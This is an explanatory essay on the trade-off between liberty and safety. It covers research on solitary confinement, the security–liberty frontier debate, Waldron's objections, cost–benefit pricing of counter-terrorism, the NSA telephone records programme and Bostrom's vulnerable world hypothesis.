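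Hobbes would not have accepted all of this. He thought people had grounds to object only to their own punishment, and that the sovereign was still free to punish them. Donelson holds that a sovereign loses authority by defeating the purposes for which everyone joined the contract, so even a citizen who has never been arrested has grounds to object if most other people in the country are in prison.

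A follower of Hobbes might reply that crime also destroys industry and discovery, and that mass imprisonment could be the only way to control it. Donelson accepts this. His argument gives a *pro tanto* reason against mass imprisonment, which is a reason that stronger ones could outweigh. Mass imprisonment would still be an evil even if a country were right to choose it as the lesser one.

The thought experiment makes the third premise hard to deny. It counts even more strongly against a state that locks people up for their own protection, because those people may have done nothing wrong, while Donelson's prisoners have broken fair laws.

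It is less clear that Donelson has found what is missing. If the work-release programme let every prisoner farm, invent and study all day, the country would have plenty of industry, discovery and creation, but it would still seem unfree. One explanation is that the prisoners could do these things only with permission that the prison could withdraw. Republicans would say that this domination explains the problem better than a shortage of projects does. Donelson's phrase about the free pursuit of happiness suggests that he could agree. Someone who cares only about welfare would instead say that confined people are unhappy even in comfortable cells. So the argument shows that something besides safety matters, but a further argument is needed to show that this is liberty and that it matters for its own sake.

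A few prisoners have preferred death to life in isolation. *Worse than Death*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, decided not to ask for clemency. His lawyer said that a future of nothing but solitary confinement did not appeal to him.

### Harm in solitary confinement

The argument about safety depends on what happens to real prisoners. A prisoner in solitary confinement usually spends 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a small cell, with few visits and little to do. *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) examined the medical records of 244,699 stays in New York City's jails between January 2010 and January 2013. Clinical staff had recorded 2,182 acts of self-harm, of which 103 were potentially fatal and seven led to death. The 7.3 per cent of stays that included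 any time in solitary accounted for 53.3 per cent of the acts.

People who harm themselves may differ from other inmates in ways that also make them more likely to be put in solitary. Kaba and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, serious mental illness and length of stay. The adjusted odds of self-harm were still 6.9 times as high among inmates who had spent time in solitary as among those who had not. The odds of potentially fatal self-harm were 6.3 times as high.

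The paper's table of rates and its text disagree about when the self-harm took place. In the table, inmates who were ever in solitary harmed themselves at 6.6 times the rate of other inmates on the days they spent there, and at 2.1 times that rate on their other days. The text reverses these figures. The table is probably right, because the text's separate figures for potentially fatal self-harm agree with it.

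First acts of self-harm were most common shortly before people entered solitary. Inmates often waited days or weeks for a cell after staff had sentenced them to isolation, and staff might move someone who self-harmed to a treatment unit instead. Many told clinicians they would do anything to escape solitary. Some of the self-harm was therefore an attempt to avoid solitary rather than a result of being there. This weakens the case that isolation itself causes self-harm, though it shows how much inmates feared being isolated.

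New York City later provided a rough test when it ended solitary confinement for adolescents in its jails in February 2015. According to *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm* (2022), adolescents harmed themselves during 4.2 per cent of jail stays before the ban and 3.4 per cent afterwards. Self-harm fell, as expected, but the change was small, and other conditions in the jails may have changed over the same period.

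Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release*, asked whether the harm lasts. They followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina's prisons between 2000 and 2015 and matched them with the state's death records. They then compared people who had spent time in solitary with people who had not, after adjusting for age, sex, race, type of conviction, length of sentence and mental health treatment. Their main results were:

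| Outcome after release | Increase in risk for people who had been in solitary | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause, first year | 24% | 12% to 38% |
| Suicide, first year | 78% | 19% to 167% |
| Homicide, first year | 54% | 24% to 91% |
| Opioid overdose death, first two weeks | 127% | 16% to 343% |

The risk of death in the first year after release was 17 per cent higher for people whom the prison had isolated once, and 38 per cent higher for those it had isolated more often, than for those it had not isolated. This pattern could mean that isolation does lasting damage, or that prisons isolate the most troubled people most often. Those who had been in solitary were nearly twice as likely to have a conviction for violence, and the researchers had no record of why the prison had isolated them. The absolute difference was also modest. Before adjustment, there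 were about 7.2 deaths per 1,000 person-years in that first year among people who had been in solitary, and about 6.6 among the rest.

These people died after their release, so the study is evidence that solitary can leave people less safe later, but it does not measure how safe they were in the cell. *The Impacts of Solitary Confinement*, a policy briefing, reports that between 2015 and 2019 the suicide rate in New York State was more than five times as high in solitary as among prisoners in general. That figure is not adjusted for differences between the two groups.

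Reviews of the wider research report more mixed results. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of being put in solitary as a punishment were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder as for other prisoners, so some of the illness researchers find in solitary was present beforehand. The paper also describes an earlier meta-analysis of prisoners isolated for administrative reasons, which found more anxiety but no effect on self-harm or psychosis. Another meta-analysis, *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020), covered all kinds of solitary and found moderately worse symptoms of depression, anxiety, psychosis and hostility.

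Doubt about the size of the effect will probably remain, because nobody could ethically assign prisoners to solitary at random. But the second premise is only that people in solitary are not among the safest people alive, and their rates of suicide and self-harm are enough to show that. It does not require a precise figure, or even proof that solitary causes the harm. *Risk factors for self-harm in prison* reports that even in the general prison population, 5 to 6 per cent of men and 20 to 24 per cent of women harm themselves each year, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of adults outside.

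The conclusion is weak, however, because a single counterexample refutes only the belief that every loss of liberty makes people safer, which hardly anyone holds. People usually claim that a particular restriction will prevent a particular harm, and a high suicide rate in solitary cells is not evidence against such a claim about, for example, a speed limit.

### Isolation for a prisoner's own protection

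Isolation sometimes protects people. Prisons use it for inmates whom others are likely to attack, and call it protective custody or protective segregation. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, gives the example of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. Officials at first kept him in solitary because they feared for his safety. After he left solitary, there were two attempts on his life, and the second killed him.

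Dahmer's case is the closest real example of the total safety in the comparison, because the prison isolated him for his own protection. Isolation can keep attackers away from a prisoner, but it doesn't stop him from harming himself and may make that more likely. Whether it makes him safer overall depends on which danger is greater. Dahmer was plainly in more danger from other inmates, but a frightened eighteen-year-old with a mental illness may be in more danger alone in a cell.

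Many of the conditions that make solitary confinement harmful are also unnecessary for protection. A prison has to separate a vulnerable prisoner from attackers, but it can still allow that prisoner a window, visitors, work and the company of others who pose no danger to one another. In a Louisiana survey described by Giguère and colleagues, prisoners isolated as a punishment were about twice as likely to harm themselves as those isolated for administrative or protective reasons. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that the conditions and purpose of isolation affect how much harm it does.

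The United Nations' standards for the treatment of prisoners, which the General Assembly revised in 2015 and named after Nelson Mandela, limit the use of solitary confinement. The Mandela Rules define it as confinement for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit it if it is indefinite or lasts more than 15 consecutive days, and otherwise allow it only in exceptional cases, as a last resort, for as short a time as possible and subject to independent review. The Rules are not a binding treaty. In North Carolina, Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the prison stays that included solitary confinement involved more than 14 days of it.

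The definition depends on a prisoner's living conditions, whatever the reason for them, so a prison cannot avoid the limits by calling the isolation protective. To protect someone for longer than 15 days, it has to allow more human contact.

### Restrictions short of prison

A prison controls where people sleep, whom they see and what they do all day, and much of its badness comes from that combination. A mild restriction, such as requiring a licence to buy certain toxins, takes away one option and leaves people to run the rest of their lives. It is therefore not a small version of a prison, though opponents of a new security law sometimes describe it as a step towards turning the country into one. Donelson similarly says that fines, or the imprisonment of one person, do not make a whole society unfree, but he acknowledges leaving for later the question of how much imprisonment would. Many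 small restrictions could add up to something like a prison, so it is reasonable to ask what a law would add to those already in force, and the comparison with prison can't answer that alone.

Prisons exist mainly to protect people other than the prisoners. Supporters of solitary confinement defend it the same way. *Evaluating Solitary Confinement* (Beck, 2017) reports that the head of New York's prison officers' union blamed limits on solitary for a one-third rise in assaults on officers over a decade. Reformers replied that the rise had begun long before the limits. If the union was right, isolating some people made others safer, even if it harmed those in the cells. But if a state confined everyone, only the guards would be left outside to benefit.

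Another difference is that prisoners cannot hold the people who control them to account. Time's *The Social Cost of Solitary Confinement* points out that prison administrators, rather than judges or juries, decide who goes into solitary in the United States, and that what happens there can escape outside oversight. Beck lists "reckless eyeballing" and owning too many postage stamps among the offences for which federal prisons can move inmates or confine them to quarters. Some of the danger of prison may therefore come from administrators' unchecked power rather than from the restrictions themselves. Citizens under a curfew are better protected than prisoners if they can vote, sue and speak to journalists.

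This reply works only for states that actually allow such checks. Someone who makes it accepts the blog's main point, that people are not safe under a government that can do anything to them, and denies only that every restriction creates such a government. The blog's remedy, that the state should act only after someone has suffered harm, goes much further than that point requires. Under that rule, the police would have to let a drunk driver continue until he hit somebody.

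The argument about value is narrow too, because it refutes only people who would give up everything else for safety. Eisenhower was addressing them, since his sentence begins with "if all that Americans want". A supporter of compulsory vaccination, or even of universal surveillance, can agree that safety isn't everything and still think the measure is worth what people would lose. But officials sometimes defend a measure by saying only that it will save lives. Confining everyone to a well-guarded room might also save lives, so officials need to explain what people would lose and why the protection is worth it.

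## Whether liberty and safety trade off

When a government asks people to accept less liberty, it usually promises them more safety. Posner and Vermeule (2007) defend this exchange in *Terror in the Balance* and argue that governments should have wide latitude to make it in an emergency. Critics reply that the promised safety often doesn't follow, or that the people who become safer are not the ones who lost liberty.

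### The frontier

In their trade-off thesis, Posner and Vermeule argue that liberty and security both improve people's lives, so a government should not pursue either without regard to the other. By security they mean the state's ability to protect people, mainly from terrorism, which is closer to plain safety than to Waldron's fuller idea of security. *The Social Cost Frontier* (Blackman 2011) describes their diagram, which resembles the economist's guns-and-butter curve. Liberty is on one axis and security on the other, and a curve called the trade-off frontier shows the policies from which a government cannot increase either one without reducing the other.

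Invented scores for four airport policies show how it works:

| Policy | Liberty | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 9 | 3 |
| Scanning all luggage | 7 | 7 |
| Detaining travellers from certain countries | 5 | 5 |
| Strip-searching everyone | 2 | 8 |

Detention lies inside the frontier, because scanning luggage gives people both more liberty and more safety. The other policies lie on the frontier. An airport that already scans luggage can make travellers safer only by strip-searching them, which reduces their liberty, and freer only by dropping the checks, which reduces their safety.

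The best policy depends on how much people value safety relative to liberty. If a point of safety is worth *w* points of liberty, scanning is worth 7 + 7*w*, having no checks is worth 9 + 3*w*, and strip-searching is worth 2 + 8*w*. Scanning is best for anyone whose *w* is between 0.5 and 5. Detention is worth 5 + 5*w*, so scanning is better than detention at every value of *w*.

Posner and Vermeule agree that a society cannot tell from the curve alone which point to choose, because the choice depends on its members' values. The curve also moves when circumstances change. If terrorists develop a bomb that scanners miss, people whose values have not changed may have reason to accept a heavier restriction.

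Posner and Vermeule also argue that in an emergency the executive can act quickly and secretly and has most of the information about the threat, while judges know less and work slowly. A court that strikes down a measure may therefore leave people worse off. They would let the government use any measure that passes an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, and they do not want judges to second-guess it on constitutional grounds.

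The diagram supports deference to officials only if they know roughly where the frontier lies, and the record of the US Department of Homeland Security casts doubt on that. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, report that the department often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, and then added the scores. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80, while a less important one that terrorists were certain to attack might score 40. The department also began installing body scanners, at $1.2 billion a year, apparently without the cost–benefit study that government auditors had called important. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council expressed low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses. Judges may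 be no better at estimating risks, but they can ask whether officials have estimated them.

### Policies inside the frontier

The main reply to the trade-off thesis is that states could often allow more liberty without losing any safety. *Less Safe, Less Free* (2007), by the lawyers David Cole and Jules Lobel, argues that mass preventive detention and abusive interrogation after 2001 cost people liberty and also made another attack more likely. Harsh measures alienated communities whose members might have reported a plot, made other countries less willing to help and gave al-Qaeda recruiting material, which could bring in more terrorists than detention removed.

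Waldron reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in 2007 and was most impressed by its examination of the government's claims of success. The Justice Department had listed 515 deportations among its achievements against terrorism. Cole and Lobel pointed out that the FBI did not normally allow terrorism suspects to be deported, so it must have cleared the people who were.

Waldron also found a weakness in Cole and Lobel's case. The United States had suffered almost no further attacks since 2001, which the government cited as proof that its policy worked. Cole and Lobel answered that the government had foiled hardly any serious plots. But if hardly anyone was plotting an attack, it is harder to believe that the policy was making attacks much more likely.

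Airport security is a less disputed example of a safety measure with dangerous effects. Some people made short trips by car instead of flying to avoid airport delays, although driving was more dangerous. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the additional road deaths cost $32 billion between 2001 and 2011. The screening may still have made travellers safer overall, but counting only the attacks it prevented would overstate its benefit.

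Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replied that such examples are consistent with the trade-off thesis. The thesis is only that a government inside the frontier, which can improve both goods, must eventually reach a point where it can't. Vermeule therefore thinks everyone should accept it.

He is right about the curve, but this defence makes the thesis much less useful to a minister who wants a new power. Even if a frontier exists, the minister would still have to show that the country has reached it and that the new power would move policy along it. A government may not have made every change that would improve both liberty and safety, because officials get credit for visible measures and the foreigners who often bear the burden cannot vote against them.

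Ordinary talk of balance makes these failures easier to overlook. In *The Trouble With “Balance” Metaphors*, Sanchez (2011) argues that people who picture privacy and security on a pair of scales will tend to assume that any loss of privacy must make them more secure. He thinks this helps explain the appeal of "security theatre", measures that look protective but achieve little.

### Waldron's objections to balance

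In *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy* (2009), Macdonald distinguishes the trade-off thesis from the image of scales and criticizes both. The best-known criticism of the image is Waldron's *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003).

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a right as one more consideration to be weighed against others. Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, explains that Waldron had in mind theorists such as John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin and Robert Nozick. Rawls gave liberty lexical priority, so that no gain in other social goods could make up for its loss. Dworkin described rights as trumps, and Nozick described them as constraints on how anyone may pursue a goal. On these views, the main reason the state may restrict a right is to protect other people's rights, and public benefit alone is not enough.

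Waldron accepts that security could still justify restricting liberty if people have a right to security. But he thinks advocates of a new balance must then explain why one person's right should yield to another's, and show that the restriction would substantially increase people's security.

But treating security as a right may not protect civil liberties. In *Who Holds the Balance?*, Sagar (2009) summarises an argument by the political theorist Richard Tuck. Tuck feared that people who rank rights will put the right to life first and let it override the others. He thought utilitarians might protect liberty better, because they can treat security as one important interest among several. Posner and Vermeule, who judge policies by total welfare, could welcome that argument.

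Waldron's objection about distribution applies to them more directly. His 2007 review contrasts a seat-belt law with the removal of some Muslim men from a flight because a passenger had seen them praying. Under the law, each person gives up a little liberty for their own safety, whereas on the flight the Muslim men lost liberty and the other passengers gained whatever safety there was to gain. Cole's article "Their Liberties, Our Security" had made a similar point about the detention of thousands of young Arab and Muslim men after September 2001. Luban (2014), in *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, denies that giving up someone else's rights for one's own security is a trade-off.

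An average can hide large losses of liberty for a few people. Suppose a hundred people each have ten points of liberty, and a new law takes eight points from two of them. Average liberty falls only from 10 to 9.84. The same people may also lose safety. In July 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician. A measure of total welfare can count his death in full, but it does not capture whether it was fair to expose people who resembled the suspects to that danger.

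Waldron also argues that reducing liberty usually increases the government's power, which is "always and endemically liable to abuse". A power of detention may protect people from terrorists while putting them in greater danger from officials, who may keep the power after the emergency ends. Posner and Vermeule could count both dangers when they measure safety. But the government would then have to estimate how often it would abuse its own powers, and it has an obvious reason to choose a low figure.

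Finally, Waldron thinks that much of the public pressure to reduce liberties is symbolic. After an attack, people want their government to do something striking, and a severe measure may satisfy them whether or not it works. He denies that calming an angry public can justify taking away someone's liberty. A measure that only calms the public reduces liberty without increasing safety, so it lies inside the frontier.

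Secrecy can prevent people from finding out whether a measure is merely symbolic. Sagar imagines a government that imposes a curfew, saying that a neighbouring country is about to invade. Citizens ask how likely an invasion is and how a curfew would help. The government replies that answering would expose its sources, and it is also the judge of whether that is true. Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer to the executive partly because it knows more, but this also lets officials exaggerate a threat without anyone being able to correct them. Sagar concludes that citizens may not learn for years, if ever, whether the trade was worthwhile.

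### Liberty and security as conditions for each other

Opponents of security measures often quote Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who give up "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. Benjamin Wittes, in Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*, explains that Franklin was writing about a tax dispute. In 1755 the Pennsylvania Assembly wanted to tax the lands of the Penn family, which ruled the colony from afar, to pay for frontier defence. The governor the family had appointed kept vetoing the tax. The family later offered money for defence if the Assembly would accept that it had no power to tax the family's land. The essential liberty was therefore the legislature's right to govern, and "purchase" was probably meant literally.

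Franklin wanted the Assembly to keep its liberty so that it could pay for people's security. Even read without this history, his words are a criticism only of giving up an essential liberty for a small, temporary gain in safety. They do not rule out giving up a minor liberty for a large, lasting gain.

Wittes proposes that liberty and security are in a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other but can also threaten it. Government surveillance can destroy freedom, but it can also make an online platform safe enough for people to trade and talk there. Posner and Vermeule could describe the second effect as a move from inside their security-liberty frontier towards it, so the metaphor is compatible with their thesis. The metaphor is useful because it prompts people to look for such moves before they give up liberty or security.

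The political theorist Mark Neocleous goes further and calls the idea of balance a liberal myth. In his view, it hides liberalism's central concern, which is security rather than liberty, and this concern is why liberals are so poor at resisting demands for more security. Meisels partly supports him. She shares Waldron's doubts about balance, but her reason is that people enter the social contract for security, so safety has to come first. Locke's example counts against Neocleous, because Locke also thought that people set up a state to escape insecurity, yet he concluded that they should not accept an absolute ruler.

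Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) offers a more careful argument for the importance of security:

1. Everyone has a right to something, such as freedom of assembly.
2. People cannot enjoy anything as a right if others can credibly threaten to kill, rape or beat them for exercising it.
3. If people have a right to something, they also have a right to whatever they need in order to enjoy it as a right.
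4. Therefore everyone has a right to physical security.

Shue calls a right basic if people need it to enjoy every other right, and he thinks a society should not sacrifice a basic right for one that is not basic. He counts security, subsistence and some liberties, including freedom of movement, as basic. His argument therefore seems to favour security over most civil liberties when they conflict, but not over the basic ones. And threats to security can come from the police as easily as from terrorists.

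Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, takes up the argument that rights are worth nothing without security because it threatens a common defence of civil liberties. That defence says people should be braver and accept more danger for the sake of their rights, which is pointless if the rights are worth nothing without security. Waldron's comparison with an astronaut who will never fly shows why security still need not always come first. People need more than security to enjoy a right of assembly, so a government that bans assemblies to keep people secure has not helped them enjoy that right.

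Safety also comes in degrees. A woman who faces a one in ten chance of assault whenever she attends a meeting cannot really enjoy her freedom of assembly. If the chance is one in a million, halving it would hardly change what she can do. Shue's argument is therefore strongest where people are in serious danger, and gives little support for further restrictions in a country that is already fairly safe.

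Politicians have nevertheless used a similar argument to defend such restrictions. Philip Ruddock, Australia's attorney-general, said in 2004 that Australians' keeping their civil liberties depended on effective anti-terrorism laws. Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security?*, objects that if people must be secure before they can have rights, they will ask for more security than any government can provide. People would then have rights only in peaceful times, although rights exist partly to restrain governments when times are dangerous.

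### Pricing a security measure

A government that wants to know whether a measure is worthwhile could try to put a price on both sides of the exchange. Mueller and Stewart use a break-even calculation, which they also explained in Slate. Instead of guessing how often terrorists will attack, they work out how many attacks there would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. If a measure costs *C* a year and cuts by a proportion *r* the losses from attacks that cost *L* each, the break-even number is:

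*n* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

For example, a measure might cost $1 billion a year and cut losses from attacks by 10 per cent. If each attack would otherwise cost $5 billion, the measure saves $0.5 billion per attack, so it pays for itself only if there would otherwise be at least two attacks a year. If people also lose liberty they value at $0.5 billion a year, the total cost is $1.5 billion a year and the break-even number rises to three attacks.

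Mueller and Stewart applied this method to the additional money that the United States had spent on domestic security since 2001. They found that the spending would pay for itself only if each year it dealt with 1,667 otherwise successful attacks costing $100 million each, or 167 costing $1 billion each. Their results are consistent with public spending of about $75 billion a year and a 45 per cent reduction in losses, since $75 billion divided by 0.45 is about $167 billion. An article in Nieman Watchdog puts the losses from an attack like the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people, at no more than $5 billion. The spending would have to deal with more than 30 such attacks a year to pay for itself.

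The results depend heavily on the size of the attack. If the illustrative measure were aimed at a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, it would be worth its cost even if such a catastrophe were expected only once every 500 years. Counting the lost liberty would shorten that interval to about 333 years. Either figure would be very hard to check against experience. Counting the lost liberty also makes little difference to a government that already expects a catastrophe every century.

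Mueller and Stewart's table of costs includes passengers' delays, road deaths and insurance premiums, which all have a fairly obvious price, but it omits lost civil liberties. The $0.5 billion in the illustration is not based on any such price. Asking people what they would pay to keep a liberty would give more weight to the rich, and averaging their answers would hide the few who would lose most. People who think of rights as constraints would reject the question, because a high enough payment to everyone else could then justify detaining an innocent person.

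Trading liberty for safety at a single rate also assumes that the two share a common measure. Sanchez points out that privacy alone covers many interests, such as keeping strangers out of one's home, hiding embarrassing facts and not having the state record one's movements. In a 1988 case, Justice Antonin Scalia compared this sort of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Governments still have to choose between such goods, but listing the losses separately would at least let people see what was being given up.

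Pricing can also undervalue safety. Mueller and Stewart approve of telling people that their own chance of dying in a terrorist attack is close to zero, but Waldron thinks this is misleading. More than 99.99 per cent of Americans survived the attacks of 2001, and the same would be true after three attacks of that size, but no society could treat the difference between one such attack and three as trivial. A break-even calculation avoids part of this problem because it counts total losses rather than each person's odds. It still leaves out much of the damage if it counts deaths and buildings but not the confidence with which people go about their lives.

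### What bulk telephone records achieved

One American programme shows how hard it is to tell what people have gained by giving up liberty. After 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting telephone records in bulk. Susan Landau and Asaf Lubin's *Evaluating the NSA's Telephony Metadata Program* (abstract in Schneier) explains that major telephone companies had to supply daily records of all calls to, from or within the United States. The records listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said.

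The public learned the details only in June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked them. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment*, note that President Obama welcomed the debate that followed while his administration tried to prosecute Snowden for starting it. Until then most citizens, like those in Sagar's hypothetical, could not judge the measure because they did not know about it.

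The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with access to secret files, reported on the programme in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. A majority of the board recommended that the government end the programme.

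Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a system in which the NSA requested records from phone companies. According to Government Executive's *The Costs of Spying* (2020), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that this system cost $100 million in four years and produced unique information only twice. A statement in the PCLOB report says that the system's specific benefit was to let the NSA obtain call records for a suspect's contacts fairly quickly, without a separate court order for each contact. The statement adds that a better-designed programme might succeed.

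These findings do not prove that the original programme failed a purely financial test. Marshall-Genzer (2015) reports Mueller's estimate that it cost more than $100 million a year. At $100 million, it would have paid for itself by preventing one $5 billion attack every 50 years, so seven years without a success is weak evidence that it would never pay for itself. But that calculation leaves out the lost privacy of almost everyone in the country. If 300 million people each valued that loss at only a dollar a year, the programme would have had to prevent such an attack every 12.5 years.

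Other kinds of surveillance have achieved more. In July 2014 the same board found that a programme targeting foreigners outside the United States had helped the government discover and disrupt terrorist plots. The poor results of the bulk telephone records programme are therefore evidence against that programme, not against surveillance in general.

### What people would give up

Posner and Vermeule think the best point on the frontier depends on people's values, which researchers had an unusual chance to study during the 2020 pandemic. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2020), Marcella Alsan and colleagues used surveys of more than 370,000 people in 15 countries. They asked what people would sacrifice for better public health, including some of their own rights and freedoms, privacy protections and normal democratic procedures. Many were willing to give up some liberty, so they did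 not treat civil liberties as sacred.

People at greater risk from the disease were more willing to accept restrictions, while poorer people were less willing. The difference between rich and poor is a problem for setting policy by the average answer, because a lockdown takes much less liberty and income from someone with a large house and an office job than from someone who lives in one room and cannot work from home.

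The philosopher David McCabe, in an essay for Colgate University, describes a cartoon about a disagreement over crime in Chicago in the early 1990s. People in a violent neighbourhood asked for stronger police powers, while the American Civil Liberties Union objected from the safe suburbs. People in the suburbs had little to gain from the new powers, so they gave up little by defending freedom. But the police would have used those powers mainly on people in the violent neighbourhood, including some who had not asked for them, and the residents who had asked could not consent on their neighbours' behalf.

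Alsan and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice liberties fell gradually as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, and that giving people new information changed their views. A poll taken at the start of an emergency may therefore overstate what people will accept a year later. It is an even weaker guide if the government controls most of the information about the threat, because officials can then influence the answers they cite as public support.

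## The case for intrusive control when a few people could kill millions

Governments that ask people to trade liberty for safety usually want to stop attacks that might kill dozens or, at worst, thousands. If one person could kill hundreds of millions, people might have reason to give up far more liberty. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes this case cautiously. Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) makes it more bluntly, although Huemer is a libertarian who would like to find a good reply to it.

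### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

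Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. After the first explosions, governments might seize glass and batteries, but they could not find every piece of broken window glass. In the more hopeful of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon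 the cities, and governments keep order with paid informers, frequent raids on homes and harsh penalties for owning the banned materials.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated more exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for a world like the present one, which has three features:

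- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

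He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic controls. An attack that killed fifty million people would not meet his definition, although many people would accept heavy restrictions to prevent it.

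### Easy destruction and bad incentives

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Homemade nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer |
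| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than it is |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that well-meaning people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Scientists can miss a technology's dangers. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, other scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in theirs.

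Ordinary people are the main danger only in Type 1, so most of the argument for watching them depends on that type. Domestic surveillance would do little to stop a government from launching a first strike, and could even make wars between states worse by strengthening governments. States could usually hold polluters to account afterwards, because the damage takes time to build up.

A Type 1 technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to use and extremely destructive. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, in which case most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions in a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

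### Watching everyone

He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. Halting technological progress would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe itself. Changing people's motives would give only partial protection. That leaves preventive policing that is reliable enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance that is strong enough to make states cooperate on the gravest dangers.

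The policing could require continuous surveillance of everyone, so that officials can stop a dangerous act while it is under way. In Bostrom's illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, which analyse them immediately. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to an official, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both software and human supervisors check the officials for abuse. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use it.

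If the price of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, he writes, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not say that the price is this low now. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, this would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which was slightly more than 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and slightly less after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

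Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, described more of these everyday benefits in *Life in the Fishbowl*, a 2013 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He expected universal surveillance to reduce crime and the need for police. It could also help health officials trace an epidemic, and help rival states check that neither was secretly arming, so both could spend less on defence.

People could enjoy all these benefits even if no technology threatened to destroy civilization. But ordinary policing can tolerate many more failures than efforts to prevent a catastrophe can. A camera network that helps police solve nine burglaries out of ten is a great success, but if it stops only nine out of ten people from releasing a deadly pandemic, the tenth could still kill millions.

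Even accurate software could flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose there are 8,000, and software flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 8 million harmless ones, so about one suspect in a thousand would be dangerous, and it would miss 80 dangerous people. Continuous monitoring can do better than a single test, because officials can keep watching a suspect until the evidence is clearer. How much better depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from ordinary work.

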